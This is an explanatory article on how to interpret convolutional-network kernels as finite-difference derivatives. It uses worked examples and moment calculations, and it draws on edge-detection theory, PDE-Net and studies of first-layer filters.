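# Reading convolution kernels as discrete derivatives: why it works in the first layer and fails deeper in the network

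## Convolution kernels and discrete derivatives

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, by sliding small arrays of weights, called kernels, over them. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output, such as the name of the object in a photograph, agrees with the labels of the training images. Jiang and Zavala (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering*, trace the idea to Kunihiko Fukushima, who proposed the earliest version in 1980, and to LeNet, a network from the late 1980s that Yann LeCun and colleagues used to recognize handwritten digits.

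Engineers designed small kernels by hand long before networks learned them. Many of these kernels compute differences between neighbouring pixels, which approximate the first derivative of brightness (how fast it changes across the image) or the second (how fast that rate changes). Networks trained on photographs learn similar patterns in their first layer, so someone who knows the hand-made kernels can often recognize a learned one from the signs of its weights. Negative weights beside positive ones measure a difference in brightness, which is large at an edge. A plus-minus-plus pattern measures a second derivative, which is large on a thin line or a small spot.

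This reading depends on the kernel's input, and only the first layer of a network receives the image. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, so a kernel there can have exactly the shape of a derivative and still reveal little, by itself, about the image.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A grayscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, with larger numbers for brighter pixels. A colour image consists of three such grids for red, green and blue, and each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer takes a stack of input channels and produces a stack of output channels. To produce output channel j it uses one two-dimensional slice of weights for each input channel i:

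y_j(r, c) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_m Σ_n w_ji(m, n) · x_i(r + m, c + n)

Here r counts rows downward and c counts columns to the right. For a 3×3 kernel, m and n each run over -1, 0 and 1. The bias b_j is a constant that the layer adds at every position. The *Conv2d* reference page for PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, gives the same sum. All the weights that produce one output channel, together with their bias, make up one unit. The unit applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern produces the same response in one corner of the image as in another.

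The sum over input channels makes a single slice harder to interpret. Jiang and Zavala illustrate this with a 50×50 colour micrograph of a liquid crystal. They apply an edge kernel to one colour channel, a blurring kernel to another and a different edge kernel to the third, then add the results into one 48×48 map. They note that combining channels loses information. A large value in the map could come from any of the three channels.

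The map shrank from 50 to 48 because a 3×3 kernel centred on a border pixel would extend past the edge of the image. Many networks avoid this shrinkage by padding the image with zeros. They may also move the kernel more than one pixel at a time, and this step size is called the stride. For an input H pixels high, a kernel K pixels high, padding P on each side and stride S, the output has (H + 2P - K)/S + 1 rows, with the fraction rounded down. For example, a 7×7 kernel with padding 3 and stride 2 reduces a 224-pixel side to 112 positions.

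After the sum, most layers apply a nonlinear function to each value, usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Together with the bias, it works as a threshold. With a bias of -30, a weighted sum of 40 becomes 10 and a weighted sum of 20 becomes 0.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its response at one position. In the first layer, it is the same size as the kernel. It grows with depth. A 3×3 kernel applied to the output of another 3×3 kernel, both with stride 1, covers 5×5 pixels. If the first layer has a 7×7 kernel and stride 2, neighbouring values in its output lie two pixels apart in the image, so a 3×3 kernel in the second layer covers 7 + 2·2 = 11 pixels on a side.

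### Convolution, cross-correlation and the sign of a kernel

The operation in the formula above is, strictly speaking, cross-correlation. Mathematicians reserve the word convolution for a sum in which the kernel runs backwards. For a one-dimensional kernel u and a signal v, the two are:

cross-correlation: Σ_k u(k) · v(x + k)

convolution: Σ_k u(k) · v(x - k)

Convolution with a kernel gives the same result as cross-correlation with the kernel reversed, or rotated by 180 degrees in two dimensions. Deep-learning libraries compute cross-correlation but call it convolution. The choice doesn't affect training, because the learned weights come out mirrored. However, anyone interpreting the signs in a kernel needs to know which convention applies.

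Cross-correlation with the kernel [-1, 0, 1] yields v(x + 1) - v(x - 1), which is positive where brightness rises to the right. Convolution yields the negative of that, v(x - 1) - v(x + 1). The two operations give results of opposite sign for any antisymmetric kernel, meaning one whose weights change sign under reflection through the centre. They give the same result for a symmetric kernel such as [1, -2, 1].

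Textbooks mix the conventions. Jiang and Zavala use cross-correlation in most of their formulas, but they write the kernel for a first derivative as (1/2, 0, -1/2), which is right for true convolution and returns the negative of the derivative in PyTorch. MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of a computer-vision textbook, convolves a signal with [1, -1] to obtain each value minus the one before it. A library user would enter [-1, 1] for the same result. All kernels below use the library convention, so their weights lie over the pixels in the order written.

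Cross-correlation can also be interpreted as comparing an image with a template, the kernel. The weighted sum is large when the image patch under the kernel has high values where the kernel has high weights, so the University of Washington's *derivatives and edges* slides present cross-correlation as a way to measure similarity. For [-1, 0, 1], the derivative and template interpretations coincide because the patch most similar to the kernel, at a given contrast, is dark on the left and bright on the right.

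### Three kernels from the Taylor expansion

A row of pixels samples brightness at equally spaced points. Suppose that a smooth function f underlies the samples, and let h be the spacing. The Taylor expansion expresses the values at the two neighbours of x through the derivatives at x:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) + (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

f(x - h) = f(x) - h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) - (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

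Subtracting f(x) from the first line and dividing by h isolates the first derivative:

(f(x + h) - f(x))/h = f′(x) + (h/2) f″(x) + …

With a spacing of one pixel, h = 1, the left side is the kernel [-1, 1], called the forward difference. Its leading error is proportional to h because it compares the value at x with a neighbour on only one side. The same two pixels give a much better estimate of the slope halfway between them, where the kernel is centred.

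Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and every term with an even power of h:

(f(x + h) - f(x - h))/(2h) = f′(x) + (h²/6) f‴(x) + …

This central difference is the kernel [-1, 0, 1]/2. Its leading error is proportional to h², and the estimate belongs to the middle pixel itself. Adding the two lines instead cancels the odd powers and leaves the second derivative:

(f(x + h) - 2f(x) + f(x - h))/h² = f″(x) + (h²/12) f⁗(x) + …

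The corresponding kernel is [1, -2, 1]. It is also a difference of differences: the change in value from the middle pixel to the right one, minus the change from the left pixel to the middle one.

For f(x) = x², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere, the kernel [1, -2, 1] returns exactly 2. For f(x) = x³, whose slope is 3x², the central difference returns 3x² + 1. The extra 1 is the error term (h²/6)·f‴(x), with h = 1 and f‴(x) = 6.

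In numerical analysis, one can shrink the step size h until the error is negligible, but the pixel spacing of an image is fixed. The kernels therefore approximate derivatives well only where brightness varies gently from pixel to pixel. At a sharp boundary, the Taylor expansion gives no useful estimate, and the kernel's output is just a difference between pixel values. That difference is still useful because it is large at the boundary.

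### A step, a line and a ramp

The table gives the responses of [-1, 0, 1] and [1, -2, 1] at the interior pixels of three rows. The first kernel omits the factor 1/2 to keep the arithmetic simple, which changes only the scale of its response.

| Row of pixels | Response of [-1, 0, 1] | Response of [1, -2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Step: 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 40, 40, 0 | 0, 40, -40, 0 |
| Line: 10, 10, 50, 10, 10 | 40, 0, -40 | 40, -80, 40 |
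| Ramp: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20, 20, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |

At the third pixel of the step, [-1, 0, 1] gives -10 + 50 = 40 and [1, -2, 1] gives 10 - 20 + 50 = 40. At the next pixel, the second kernel gives 10 - 100 + 50 = -40.

The first-derivative kernel responds to a step with a run of values of the same sign. A positive run means brightness rises to the right; the reversed row 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10 would produce 0, -40, -40, 0. The kernel's response to the line is positive on one side, zero at the centre and negative on the other side. The ramp produces a constant response, so the kernel also responds to gradual shading across a wall as it does to an edge, but more weakly if the shading is gentle.

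The second-derivative kernel gives zero on the ramp because a steady slope has no curvature. Its strongest response is on the line, -80 at the centre, with weaker responses of the opposite sign on either side. On the step it gives a positive value followed by a negative one, and the edge lies where the response crosses zero between them. This zero-crossing locates the edge more sharply than the first derivative's wide run of nonzero values.

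Both kernels return zero on any uniform row because their weights sum to zero. (This sum is the first of several, called moments, that test whether a kernel computes a derivative.) Adding 100 to every pixel leaves the responses unchanged, and doubling the contrast doubles them. The image borders are an exception if the layer pads with zeros. On the step row, [-1, 0, 1] would then return 10 at the left end and -50 at the right, as if the image contained two more edges.

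The ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so [-1, 0, 1] keeps only edges that brighten to the right. A network that needs both directions also needs a unit with the opposite signs. For [1, -2, 1], the ReLU turns the response to the line from 40, -80, 40 into 40, 0, 40, which removes the strongest response, at the centre. A unit that responds on bright lines needs [-1, 2, -1], which gives 0, 80, 0 after the ReLU.

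That unit can respond more strongly to an edge than to a line, so calling it a line detector would be misleading. It produces 40 on the bright side of the edge in the step row, but only 10 at the centre of a faint line, 10, 10, 15, 10, 10. In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), David Marr and Ellen Hildreth raised the same objection to the claim that cells in the visual cortex detect bars. They pointed out that a cell with a bar-shaped receptive field responds more vigorously to a bright edge than to a dim bar. The size of a response depends on both the kind of pattern and its contrast. A kernel's signs show which pattern produces the strongest response at a given contrast, but a strong response doesn't prove that the pattern is there.

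### Prewitt, Sobel and the Laplacian

Brightness in an image can change in any direction, so the first derivative becomes a pair of numbers, the rates of change to the right and downward. Together they form the gradient. Lecture slides from EPFL describe the gradient as pointing in the direction in which brightness changes fastest. Its length, the square root of the sum of the squares of the two numbers, measures the contrast of an edge regardless of its orientation.

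The simplest way to estimate the horizontal part would be to apply [-1, 0, 1] to each row on its own. The Prewitt and Sobel kernels use three rows at once:

```
 Prewitt         Sobel           Laplacian
-1   0   1      -1   0   1       0   1   0
-1   0   1      -2   0   2       1  -4   1
-1   0   1      -1   0   1       0   1   0
```

The Prewitt kernel is the product of a column (1, 1, 1) and the row (-1, 0, 1). The Sobel kernel, which Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented at Stanford in 1968, is the product of a column (1, 2, 1) and the same row. Each kernel therefore takes a difference horizontally and averages vertically in one pass. Sobel's average gives the central row twice the weight of each of the others, so the estimate depends more on the nearest pixels.

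On a vertical boundary between regions of brightness 10 and 50, the Prewitt kernel returns 3 · 40 = 120 and the Sobel kernel returns 4 · 40 = 160. Dividing these responses by 6 and 8 respectively gives slopes in grey levels per pixel. On a horizontal boundary both kernels return zero, because the pixels to the left and right of the centre are equal in every row. Rotating either kernel by a quarter turn gives the version that measures vertical change.

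Adding the horizontal Sobel kernel to the one that measures brightening downward gives a diagonal kernel:

```
-2  -2   0
-2   0   2
 0   2   2
```

This kernel responds most to brightening toward the lower right. In general, the derivative in a direction at angle θ is cos θ times the horizontal derivative plus sin θ times the vertical one, so two kernels are enough to compute the derivative in any direction. In a learned kernel, the line between the negative and positive weights also shows the orientation of the edge.

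The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions, and its kernel is [1, -2, 1] laid horizontally plus [1, -2, 1] laid vertically. It has no preferred orientation. Jiang and Zavala note its use for locating minima and maxima of intensity. It suits this task because, at equal contrast, it responds most to spots, less to lines and least to edges. For example, a single pixel of brightness 50 on a background of 10 gives 4 · 10 - 4 · 50 = -160. A pixel on a vertical line of the same brightness gives only -80, because two of its four neighbours are also bright, and the pixels on either side of a straight vertical or horizontal edge give 40 and -40. Because the kernel weights both directions equally, its response is zero where brightness curves upward along one axis and equally downward along the other, as on a saddle, since the two second derivatives cancel.

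### Noise, scale and smoothing

Pixel values contain small random errors from the camera, and differentiation amplifies them relative to the picture. A wave sin(ωx) has the derivative ω cos(ωx), so the first derivative multiplies the amplitude by the frequency ω and the second derivative multiplies it by ω². Most of a photograph's content varies slowly, at low frequency, whereas noise that differs from pixel to pixel has much of its strength at high frequency.

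The kernel [1, -2, 1] amplifies high frequencies much more than low ones, because it multiplies a wave of frequency ω by -4 sin²(ω/2). A wave with an amplitude of 20 grey levels and a period of 40 pixels produces an output with an amplitude of about 0.5. A wave with an amplitude of one grey level that alternates from each pixel to the next produces an output with an amplitude of 4. The alternating wave is twenty times weaker than the slow one in the image but eight times stronger in the output. This is why the MIT chapter warns that noise may dominate an image derivative, and why the EPFL slides say that raw gradients are not directly usable in most real-world images.

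If the errors at different pixels are independent and have standard deviation s, the error in a kernel's response has standard deviation s times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is 1.41s for [-1, 1], 0.71s for [-1, 0, 1]/2, and 0.43s for the Sobel kernel divided by 8, although all three return the same slope on a ramp. The Sobel kernel has a smaller error than the central difference because it averages over three rows. The second-derivative kernels have larger errors, 2.45s for [1, -2, 1] and 4.47s for the Laplacian kernel.

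The remedy is to smooth the image before differentiating it. The usual smoothing kernel is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped function G whose width is its standard deviation σ. Smoothing and differentiation are both linear and act identically at every position, so their order does not matter, and one kernel can do both: the second derivative of a smoothed image equals the image convolved with the second derivative of G. Applied to the Laplacian, written ∇², this gives the Laplacian of the Gaussian. At distance r from its centre its value is

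∇²G(r) = -(1/(πσ⁴)) · (1 - r²/(2σ²)) · exp(-r²/(2σ²))

The kernel is a smooth, enlarged version of the 3×3 Laplacian. It is negative in the middle, crosses zero at r = √2·σ, and is positive in a ring outside that radius.

Marr and Hildreth built their theory of edge detection on this kernel. Their argument for the Gaussian started from scale. Brightness in a natural image changes over a wide range of distances, from the fine texture of a surface to the soft border of a shadow, and no single filter suits all of them. They therefore wanted a filter that passes only a narrow range of frequencies. They also wanted it to be compact in space, because the physical causes of brightness changes, such as creases, marks and shadow borders, are local. These two demands conflict, and the Gaussian is the best compromise between them. The University of Southampton's teaching page *Laplacian & Marr Hildreth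 Edge Detection* instead explains the Gaussian as a way to improve the response to noise.

They looked for zero-crossings of the second derivative in the smoothed image, as in the step example. Using the Laplacian, they needed only one convolution instead of one for each orientation. This method is exact only if brightness along the edge is constant or changes linearly; otherwise the zero-crossing can shift to one side of the true edge.

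Marr and Hildreth also tested a cruder kernel, a square-wave approximation to the second derivative. Its central region was as wide as the Gaussian version's, but its weights formed flat blocks. It produced relatively few zero-crossings, which they attributed to its averaging over a wider range of scales. Two kernels with similar arrangements of positive and negative weights can therefore produce noticeably different edge maps.

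Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one also gives nearly the same kernel, called a difference of Gaussians. This works because slightly widening a Gaussian changes it in proportion to its Laplacian. Marr and Hildreth showed that the difference approaches the second derivative of a Gaussian as the two widths approach each other. But the subtraction also leaves less signal as the widths get closer, so as a compromise they recommended making the wide Gaussian about 1.6 times as broad as the narrow one. At that ratio, the filter's peak sensitivity is about a third of that of the narrow Gaussian alone.

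The same relation holds for the smallest kernels. Blurring a row with [1, 2, 1]/4 and subtracting the original row is the same as applying [1, -2, 1]/4. The 3×3 Laplacian is four times the difference between the average of a pixel's four neighbours and the pixel itself. With the signs reversed, so that the centre is positive, such a kernel measures how much brighter a small patch is than its surroundings.

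## A single 3×3 kernel: what its signs show and how to test the reading

The weights of a learned kernel are seldom as tidy as those of Prewitt or Sobel. Here is a constructed example of what a first-layer unit might learn for a grayscale image:

```
-0.9   0.1   1.0
-2.1   0.0   1.9
-1.0  -0.1   1.1
```

The left column is negative, the right column is positive and the middle column is close to zero, so the kernel looks like a horizontal first derivative. The outer weights of the middle row are about twice those of the other rows, as in the Sobel kernel, but the match isn't exact. To tell whether the differences matter, we need the kernel's moments as well as its signs.

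### Computing the moments

Let x count pixels to the right of the kernel's centre and y count pixels below it, so that each runs from -1 to 1. The Taylor expansion in two variables expresses every pixel under the kernel through the brightness f and its derivatives at the centre:

f(x, y) = f + x·fx + y·fy + ½x²·fxx + xy·fxy + ½y²·fyy + …

Here fx and fy are the rates of change to the right and downward, fxx and fyy are the second derivatives in those directions, and fxy is the rate at which fx changes downward. Multiplying each pixel by its weight w(x, y) and adding the products gives the kernel's response:

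response = m00·f + m10·fx + m01·fy + ½m20·fxx + m11·fxy + ½m02·fyy + …

The coefficients are the moments m_ab = Σ xᵃyᵇ·w(x, y). For a 3×3 kernel, they reduce to sums and differences of rows, columns and corners. The table lists them for the example kernel and, for comparison, the Laplacian kernel with -4 at its centre.

| Moment | How to compute it | Example kernel | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
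| m00 | all weights added | 0 | 0 |
| m10 | right column minus left column | 4.0 + 4.0 = 8 | 0 |
| m01 | bottom row minus top row | 0.0 - 0.2 = -0.2 | 0 |
| m20 | left column plus right column | -4.0 + 4.0 = 0 | 2 |
| m11 | upper-left and lower-right corners minus the other two | 0.2 - 0.0 = 0.2 | 0 |
| m02 | top row plus bottom row | 0.2 + 0.0 = 0.2 | 2 |

The example kernel's response is therefore 8fx - 0.2fy + 0.2fxy + 0.1fyy, plus terms with higher derivatives. Like the Sobel kernel's response, it is close to eight times the horizontal derivative. The small fy term tilts the direction of greatest sensitivity by about 1.4 degrees. On a vertical boundary between brightness 10 and 50, both kernels return 160. On a horizontal boundary between the same values, the example kernel returns 0 or -8, depending on which side its centre lies, while Sobel returns 0 on either side.

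For the Laplacian, only m20 and m02 are nonzero. The response is ½·2fxx + ½·2fyy = fxx + fyy, so brightness and slope do not contribute.

A 3×3 kernel has nine weights and nine moments with a and b no larger than 2. *Learning to simulate partially known spatio-temporal dynamics with trainable difference operators* (2023) explains that each kernel corresponds to exactly one matrix of these moments and vice versa, so the weights and the moments carry the same information. *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations* (2018) treats the conversion as a change of coordinates, from weights on pixels to coefficients of derivatives.

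One can also build a kernel from derivatives. *PDO-eConvs* (2020) lists nine 3×3 kernels for this purpose, from one that copies the centre pixel to one that approximates a fourth derivative. Using these, the Sobel kernel is 8 times the central difference for fx plus 2 times the kernel for fxyy, the second vertical derivative of fx. The fxyy term comes from Sobel's averaging over three rows.

### Kernels with the same signs and different jobs

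The next kernel is also negative on the left and positive on the right:

```
-1   0   3
-2   0   3
-1   0   3
```

The kernel's weights sum to 5, and its response is 5f + 13fx + 2.5fxx + 2fyy + …. It returns 500 on a flat patch of brightness 100, but only 450 on a vertical edge from 0 to 50. A flat patch of brightness 90 also produces 450. The output therefore mixes brightness with slope, even though the signs alone suggest an edge detector.

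Subtracting the average weight, 5/9, from all nine weights removes the response to uniform brightness. The first horizontal moment, m10, stays at 13 because the horizontal offsets sum to zero across the kernel. The response becomes 13fx + 0.83fxx + 0.33fyy + …, which is mostly a horizontal derivative.

*Neural Operators with Localized Integral and Differential Kernels* (2024) proves a general version of this. Subtracting a kernel's mean, dividing by the grid spacing h and letting h shrink gives a first-order derivative in the limit, because each higher derivative carries an extra factor of h. The goal is a layer that works at any resolution, and *A neural operator view on U-Nets for inverse imaging problems* (2026) applies the same idea to U-Nets, a family of networks that turn one image into another. In an ordinary photograph, h stays at one pixel, so the second-derivative terms remain.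 For a kernel such as the Laplacian, whose first-order moments are both zero, the limit is zero, and getting a second derivative requires dividing by h² instead.

A change in one weight can have the same effect in one dimension. The kernels [-1, 2, -1] and [-1, 3, -1] have identical signs, but their sums are 0 and 1. On the step row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 they return, at the interior pixels:

| Kernel | Response | Expansion |
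|---|---|---|
| [-1, 2, -1] | 0, -40, 40, 0 | -f″ |
| [-1, 3, -1] | 10, -30, 90, 50 | f - f″ |

The kernel [-1, 2, -1] returns only the negative of the second derivative. The kernel [-1, 3, -1] sharpens the image by adding that result to the original pixel. Flat regions keep their brightness, while the dark side of an edge becomes darker and the bright side brighter. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, write a sharpening filter in the same form, as the identity minus a multiple of the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

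### A criterion for discrete derivatives

The moment calculation leads to a general test, which Lindeberg (2023) uses in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*. A kernel for the derivative of order a must return a! = a·(a - 1)·…·1 on xᵃ and zero on any lower power of x, as the true derivative does. For example, [-1, 0, 1]/2 returns 1 on x and 0 on a constant, and [1, -2, 1] returns 2 on x² and 0 on x and a constant. The five-weight kernel [-1, 2, 0, -2, 1]/2 returns 6 on x³ and passes the test for a third derivative.

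At the kernel's centre, the response to xᵃ is the sum of each weight times xᵃ at that weight's position, which is the moment of order a. The criterion therefore constrains the kernel's moments. If they differ too much from the required values, Lindeberg does not regard the kernel as a valid approximation of a derivative, whatever formula it came from.

A kernel sampled from an exact derivative formula can still fail the criterion. Sampling the second derivative of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of half a pixel gives the weights 0.016, 1.296, -3.192, 1.296, 0.016. The signs follow the correct plus-minus-plus pattern, but the kernel returns 2.72 instead of 2 on x², and -57 instead of 0 on a flat patch of brightness 100. The Gaussian is so narrow that samples one pixel apart miss most of its shape. Lindeberg instead smooths the image with a discrete counterpart of the Gaussian and then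 applies [-1, 0, 1]/2 or [1, -2, 1], which meet the criterion at any smoothing width.

In two dimensions, Lindeberg and his co-authors require a kernel for the derivative of order a in x and b in y to return a!·b! on xᵃyᵇ and zero on every product with a lower power of x or a lower power of y. After division by 8, the example kernel nearly passes this test for a first derivative in x. It returns 1 on x and 0 on a constant, as required, but -0.025 on y and 0.025 on y² instead of 0.

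The test has no fixed threshold for passing. When Lindeberg and colleagues applied it to filters from a trained network, they treated a response of about 5% or less in the wrong direction as good agreement with a first derivative, and one of about 30% as a very notable deviation. By that standard, the filter of theirs that returned 7.750 on x and -0.063 on y is in good agreement, and so is the example, at 2.5%.

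### PDE-Net: fixing the moments before training

One can also train a network whose kernels have to be derivatives, instead of testing the kernels after training. Long, Lu and colleagues (2017) did this in *PDE-Net* to discover physical laws from data. Their network predicts how a quantity on a grid, such as pollutant concentration, changes over time. They also wanted to recover the partial differential equation behind the change, which relates the quantity's rate of change in time to its derivatives in space.

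They assigned a derivative to each kernel in advance and enforced it by constraining the kernel's moments, after dividing each moment by a!·b! so that the one matching the derivative always has a target of 1. A 3×3 kernel for fx must have m10 = 1, m00 = 0 and m01 = 0, while the other six moments can vary during training. Setting m20, m11 and m02 to zero as well makes the error shrink with the square of the grid spacing. The Sobel kernel meets these conditions up to its factor of 8. If the last three moments are also set to zero, the only possible kernel is [-1, 0, 1]/2 in the middle row with zeros above and below, so there is nothing left to learn.

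A three-weight kernel is also too small to distinguish a third derivative from a first, because x³ and x have the same values at the positions -1, 0 and 1. Long and colleagues make the same point about the fifth derivative, for which three weights are too few but seven are enough.

One experiment used noisy data from a simulation of a quantity that drifts and spreads over a 50×50 grid to train networks with 5×5 and 7×7 kernels. The only assumptions about the equation were that it was linear and contained derivatives up to the fourth order, which allows 15 possible terms. The network with constrained kernels recovered coefficients close to the true ones, with some oscillation from the noise, and its coefficients for terms not in the equation were close to zero. It also predicted much better than a version with all moments fixed, especially with 7×7 kernels.

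They then removed the constraints and the derivative kernels they had started from. The free network predicted even better, which they attributed to its larger number of trainable parameters. But they could no longer identify the equation, because they didn't know which kernel corresponded to which derivative. Accurate prediction evidently doesn't require each kernel to be one clean derivative. For a linear equation, one could in principle compute the moments of the free kernels and regroup the terms by derivative, but just looking at the kernels wouldn't be enough.

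The later *PDE-Net 2.0* (2018) constrains its kernels in the same way, and their error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the grid spacing. *Improving deep learning precipitation nowcasting by using prior knowledge* (2023) applies PhyDNet, a video-prediction network, to rainfall. PhyDNet replaces the hard constraint with a penalty in the training loss that grows with the distance between each kernel's moments and those of the derivative assigned to it.

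### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

A coarser description of a kernel needs only two numbers. Reflection through the centre moves the weight at (x, y) to (-x, -y). Every kernel is the sum of a symmetric part s, which this reflection leaves unchanged, and an antisymmetric part a, whose signs it reverses:

s(x, y) = ½[w(x, y) + w(-x, -y)]

a(x, y) = ½[w(x, y) - w(-x, -y)]

For the example kernel, the parts are:

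```
 Symmetric              Antisymmetric
 0.1   0.0   0.0        -1.0   0.1   1.0
-0.1   0.0  -0.1        -2.0   0.0   2.0
 0.0   0.0   0.1        -1.0  -0.1   1.0
```

The symmetric part determines the moments for which a + b is even, including m00, m20, m11 and m02. It contains any averaging and any second derivative. The antisymmetric part determines the moments for which a + b is odd, including the two first derivatives.

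The energy of a kernel is the sum of its squared weights. The energies of the symmetric part s and the antisymmetric part a add up to the kernel's energy, because the products of s and a at opposite positions cancel. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) uses this to describe a kernel by the antisymmetric share of its energy. In the example, the symmetric part has energy 0.04 and the antisymmetric part 12.02, so the antisymmetric share is 99.7%. For the Laplacian, the share is zero.

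A high antisymmetric share doesn't guarantee that a kernel is a derivative. The misleading kernel that sums to 5 has a share of 86%, with energy 28.5 in its antisymmetric part and 4.5 in its symmetric part, yet the symmetric part produces the entire response of 500 on the flat patch. Energy gives all input patterns equal weight, but pixel values are never negative and neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so even a small amount of averaging in a kernel can produce a large output.

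A low antisymmetric share also doesn't show what a kernel does. [1, 2, 1] blurs, [1, -2, 1] computes a second derivative and [-1, 3, -1] sharpens, but all three have an antisymmetric share of zero. A single off-centre weight, by contrast, produces antisymmetric energy without computing a derivative. Frija-Altarac and Toews split the two-weight kernel [0, 2] into [1, 1] and [-1, 1], which have equal energy, so half of the kernel's energy is antisymmetric although it only doubles the value of one pixel.

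### What the bias and ReLU keep

Like [-1, 0, 1], the example kernel keeps only one polarity of edge after the ReLU. With a bias of zero, the unit outputs 160 where brightness rises from 10 to 50 from left to right, but 0 where it falls from 50 to 10, just as it outputs 0 on a blank wall.

A negative bias also removes faint edges. The kernel returns four times the contrast of a vertical edge, so a bias of -40 gives zero output for every edge with a contrast of 10 grey levels or less and reduces the response to the strong edge to 120. With a bias of 40, the unit outputs 40 on a flat patch, 60 where brightness rises by 5 levels, and 20 where it falls by 5. Faint edges of the opposite polarity therefore show up as outputs below 40, and the output is zero where brightness falls by 10 levels or more. The kernel is the same in all three cases, so any reading of what a unit detects must include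 the bias.

The ReLU also displaces thin lines. The kernel gives opposite responses on the two sides of a vertical bright line, and the ReLU keeps only the positive one, which is one pixel to the left of the line. For a line 40 levels above its background, that response is 160, as strong as for an edge with the same contrast. Frija-Altarac and Toews show the same displacement with a single bright pixel and the kernels [-1, 1] and [1, -1]. After the ReLU, one pixel remains, shifted to one side, and applying the same kernel again shifts it further.

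### Can one unit detect edges in general?

People usually count a boundary as an edge regardless of its colours or which side is brighter. Le and Kayal (2020) argue in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single unit cannot detect edges in this sense. They used a network to distinguish two kinds of 5×5 colour patches. One kind had a diagonal edge between two halves that differed by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least two colour channels. The other kind was random noise.

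Their proof uses the difference in average intensity between the two halves, measured separately for red, green and blue. Noise patches cluster around zero. Edge patches lie outside the cluster in every direction, because either half can be brighter in each channel. A single unit can only divide this space with a plane, and no plane separates a cluster from points on all sides of it.

A shorter argument gives the same result. The negative of an edge patch is also an edge patch, and the average of the two is uniform grey. If the unit's response exceeds the threshold for both, it must also exceed it for uniform grey, because the response to an average is the average of the responses. By the same reasoning, if the responses to a noise patch and its negative both fall below the threshold, the response to uniform grey must fall below it too, which is a contradiction.

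The experimental results matched the proof. After 1,000 training updates, a single unit classified 50.2% of patches correctly, no better than guessing. Le and Kayal then tried small networks with a layer of 3×3 kernels, a ReLU and an output unit that combined the results. Accuracy was 92.0% with one kernel, 98.5% with two and 99.9% with three.

They also tested VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, without training it on this task. For each layer and edge orientation, they took the unit that best separated edges from noise. Its threshold came from the test patches themselves, so the scores are upper limits. The best units scored about 56% in the first layer, 60% to 63% in the second and 87% to 98% in the third. (The text describes a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the caption of the results table names CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images.)

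These scores show that we cannot conclude that a unit responds to edges and nothing else just because its kernel has the shape of an edge detector. They do not show that first-layer kernels fail to compute derivatives, because the task requires a response to both polarities and to any combination of colours, which a derivative kernel followed by a ReLU does not give. The noise is also severe for a kernel of this size. On a grayscale version of the patches, the example kernel returns 1.6 for a vertical edge with a difference of 0.4, while noise alone produces responses with a standard deviation of about 1.0.

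Le and Kayal also designed a unit that meets the broader standard. For each colour channel c, with patch p_c and a positive weight α_c, it computes

output = Σ_c α_c·|w · (p_c - mean of p_c)| + b

Subtracting the patch's mean is equivalent to subtracting the kernel's mean, so m00 = 0 and the unit does not respond to uniform brightness. The absolute value lets it respond to changes of either polarity. Taking the absolute value in each channel before adding the channels prevents opposite changes in two colours from cancelling. On the diagonal-edge task, one such unit reached 99.9%.

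Replacing the first layer of a small VGG network with these units lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 77.5%, but raised its accuracy on negatives of the same images from 32.7% to 76.3%. Most of that gain follows from the design, since the absolute value gives a patch and its negative the same output. The ordinary network's drop from 82.8% to 32.7% on negatives is more informative, because it suggests that the later layers depend heavily on colour and on which side of an edge is brighter.

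## The first layer of networks trained on photographs

Printing a network's first-layer kernels as small pictures shows both colour and edge polarity. The simplest case is a network with grayscale input. Fleuret's lecture slides *Looking at parameters* show the 32 first-layer kernels of a LeNet trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has one grey level for each weight in the 5×5 kernel. The pictures look like edges in different orientations, which are sensible patterns for recognizing pen strokes.

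In a colour network, each first-layer kernel has three slices, one each for red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a colour picture. The best-known examples come from AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet and described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Its first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11×11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 363 weights per kernel. Fleuret shows 20 of the 64 first-layer kernels in PyTorch's version of the network and interprets several. One responds to a round green spot on red, another to a dark spot in the upper right corner, another to a diagonal red strip on blue, and several to stripes.

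Pictures of kernels can be misleading because weights can be negative and have to be rescaled for display. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) rescales each colour channel of a kernel to run from 0 to 1 in its figures, so a weight of zero may not appear as middle grey. For example, the zero in the row [-1, 0, 3] becomes 0.25, a dark grey. Rescaling the channels separately also distorts the colours, since a blue slice with tiny weights looks as strong as a red slice with large ones. The moments and sums from the previous section therefore have to be calculated from the weights themselves.

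### Oriented kernels and colour kernels

Most first-layer kernels either have parallel light and dark bands or contrast two colours. The banded kernels are usually close to grey and resemble Gabor filters, which are sine waves multiplied by a Gaussian. The colour-contrast kernels have broad patches of nearly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) notes that Gabor-like filters appear in the first layer in a wide range of settings.

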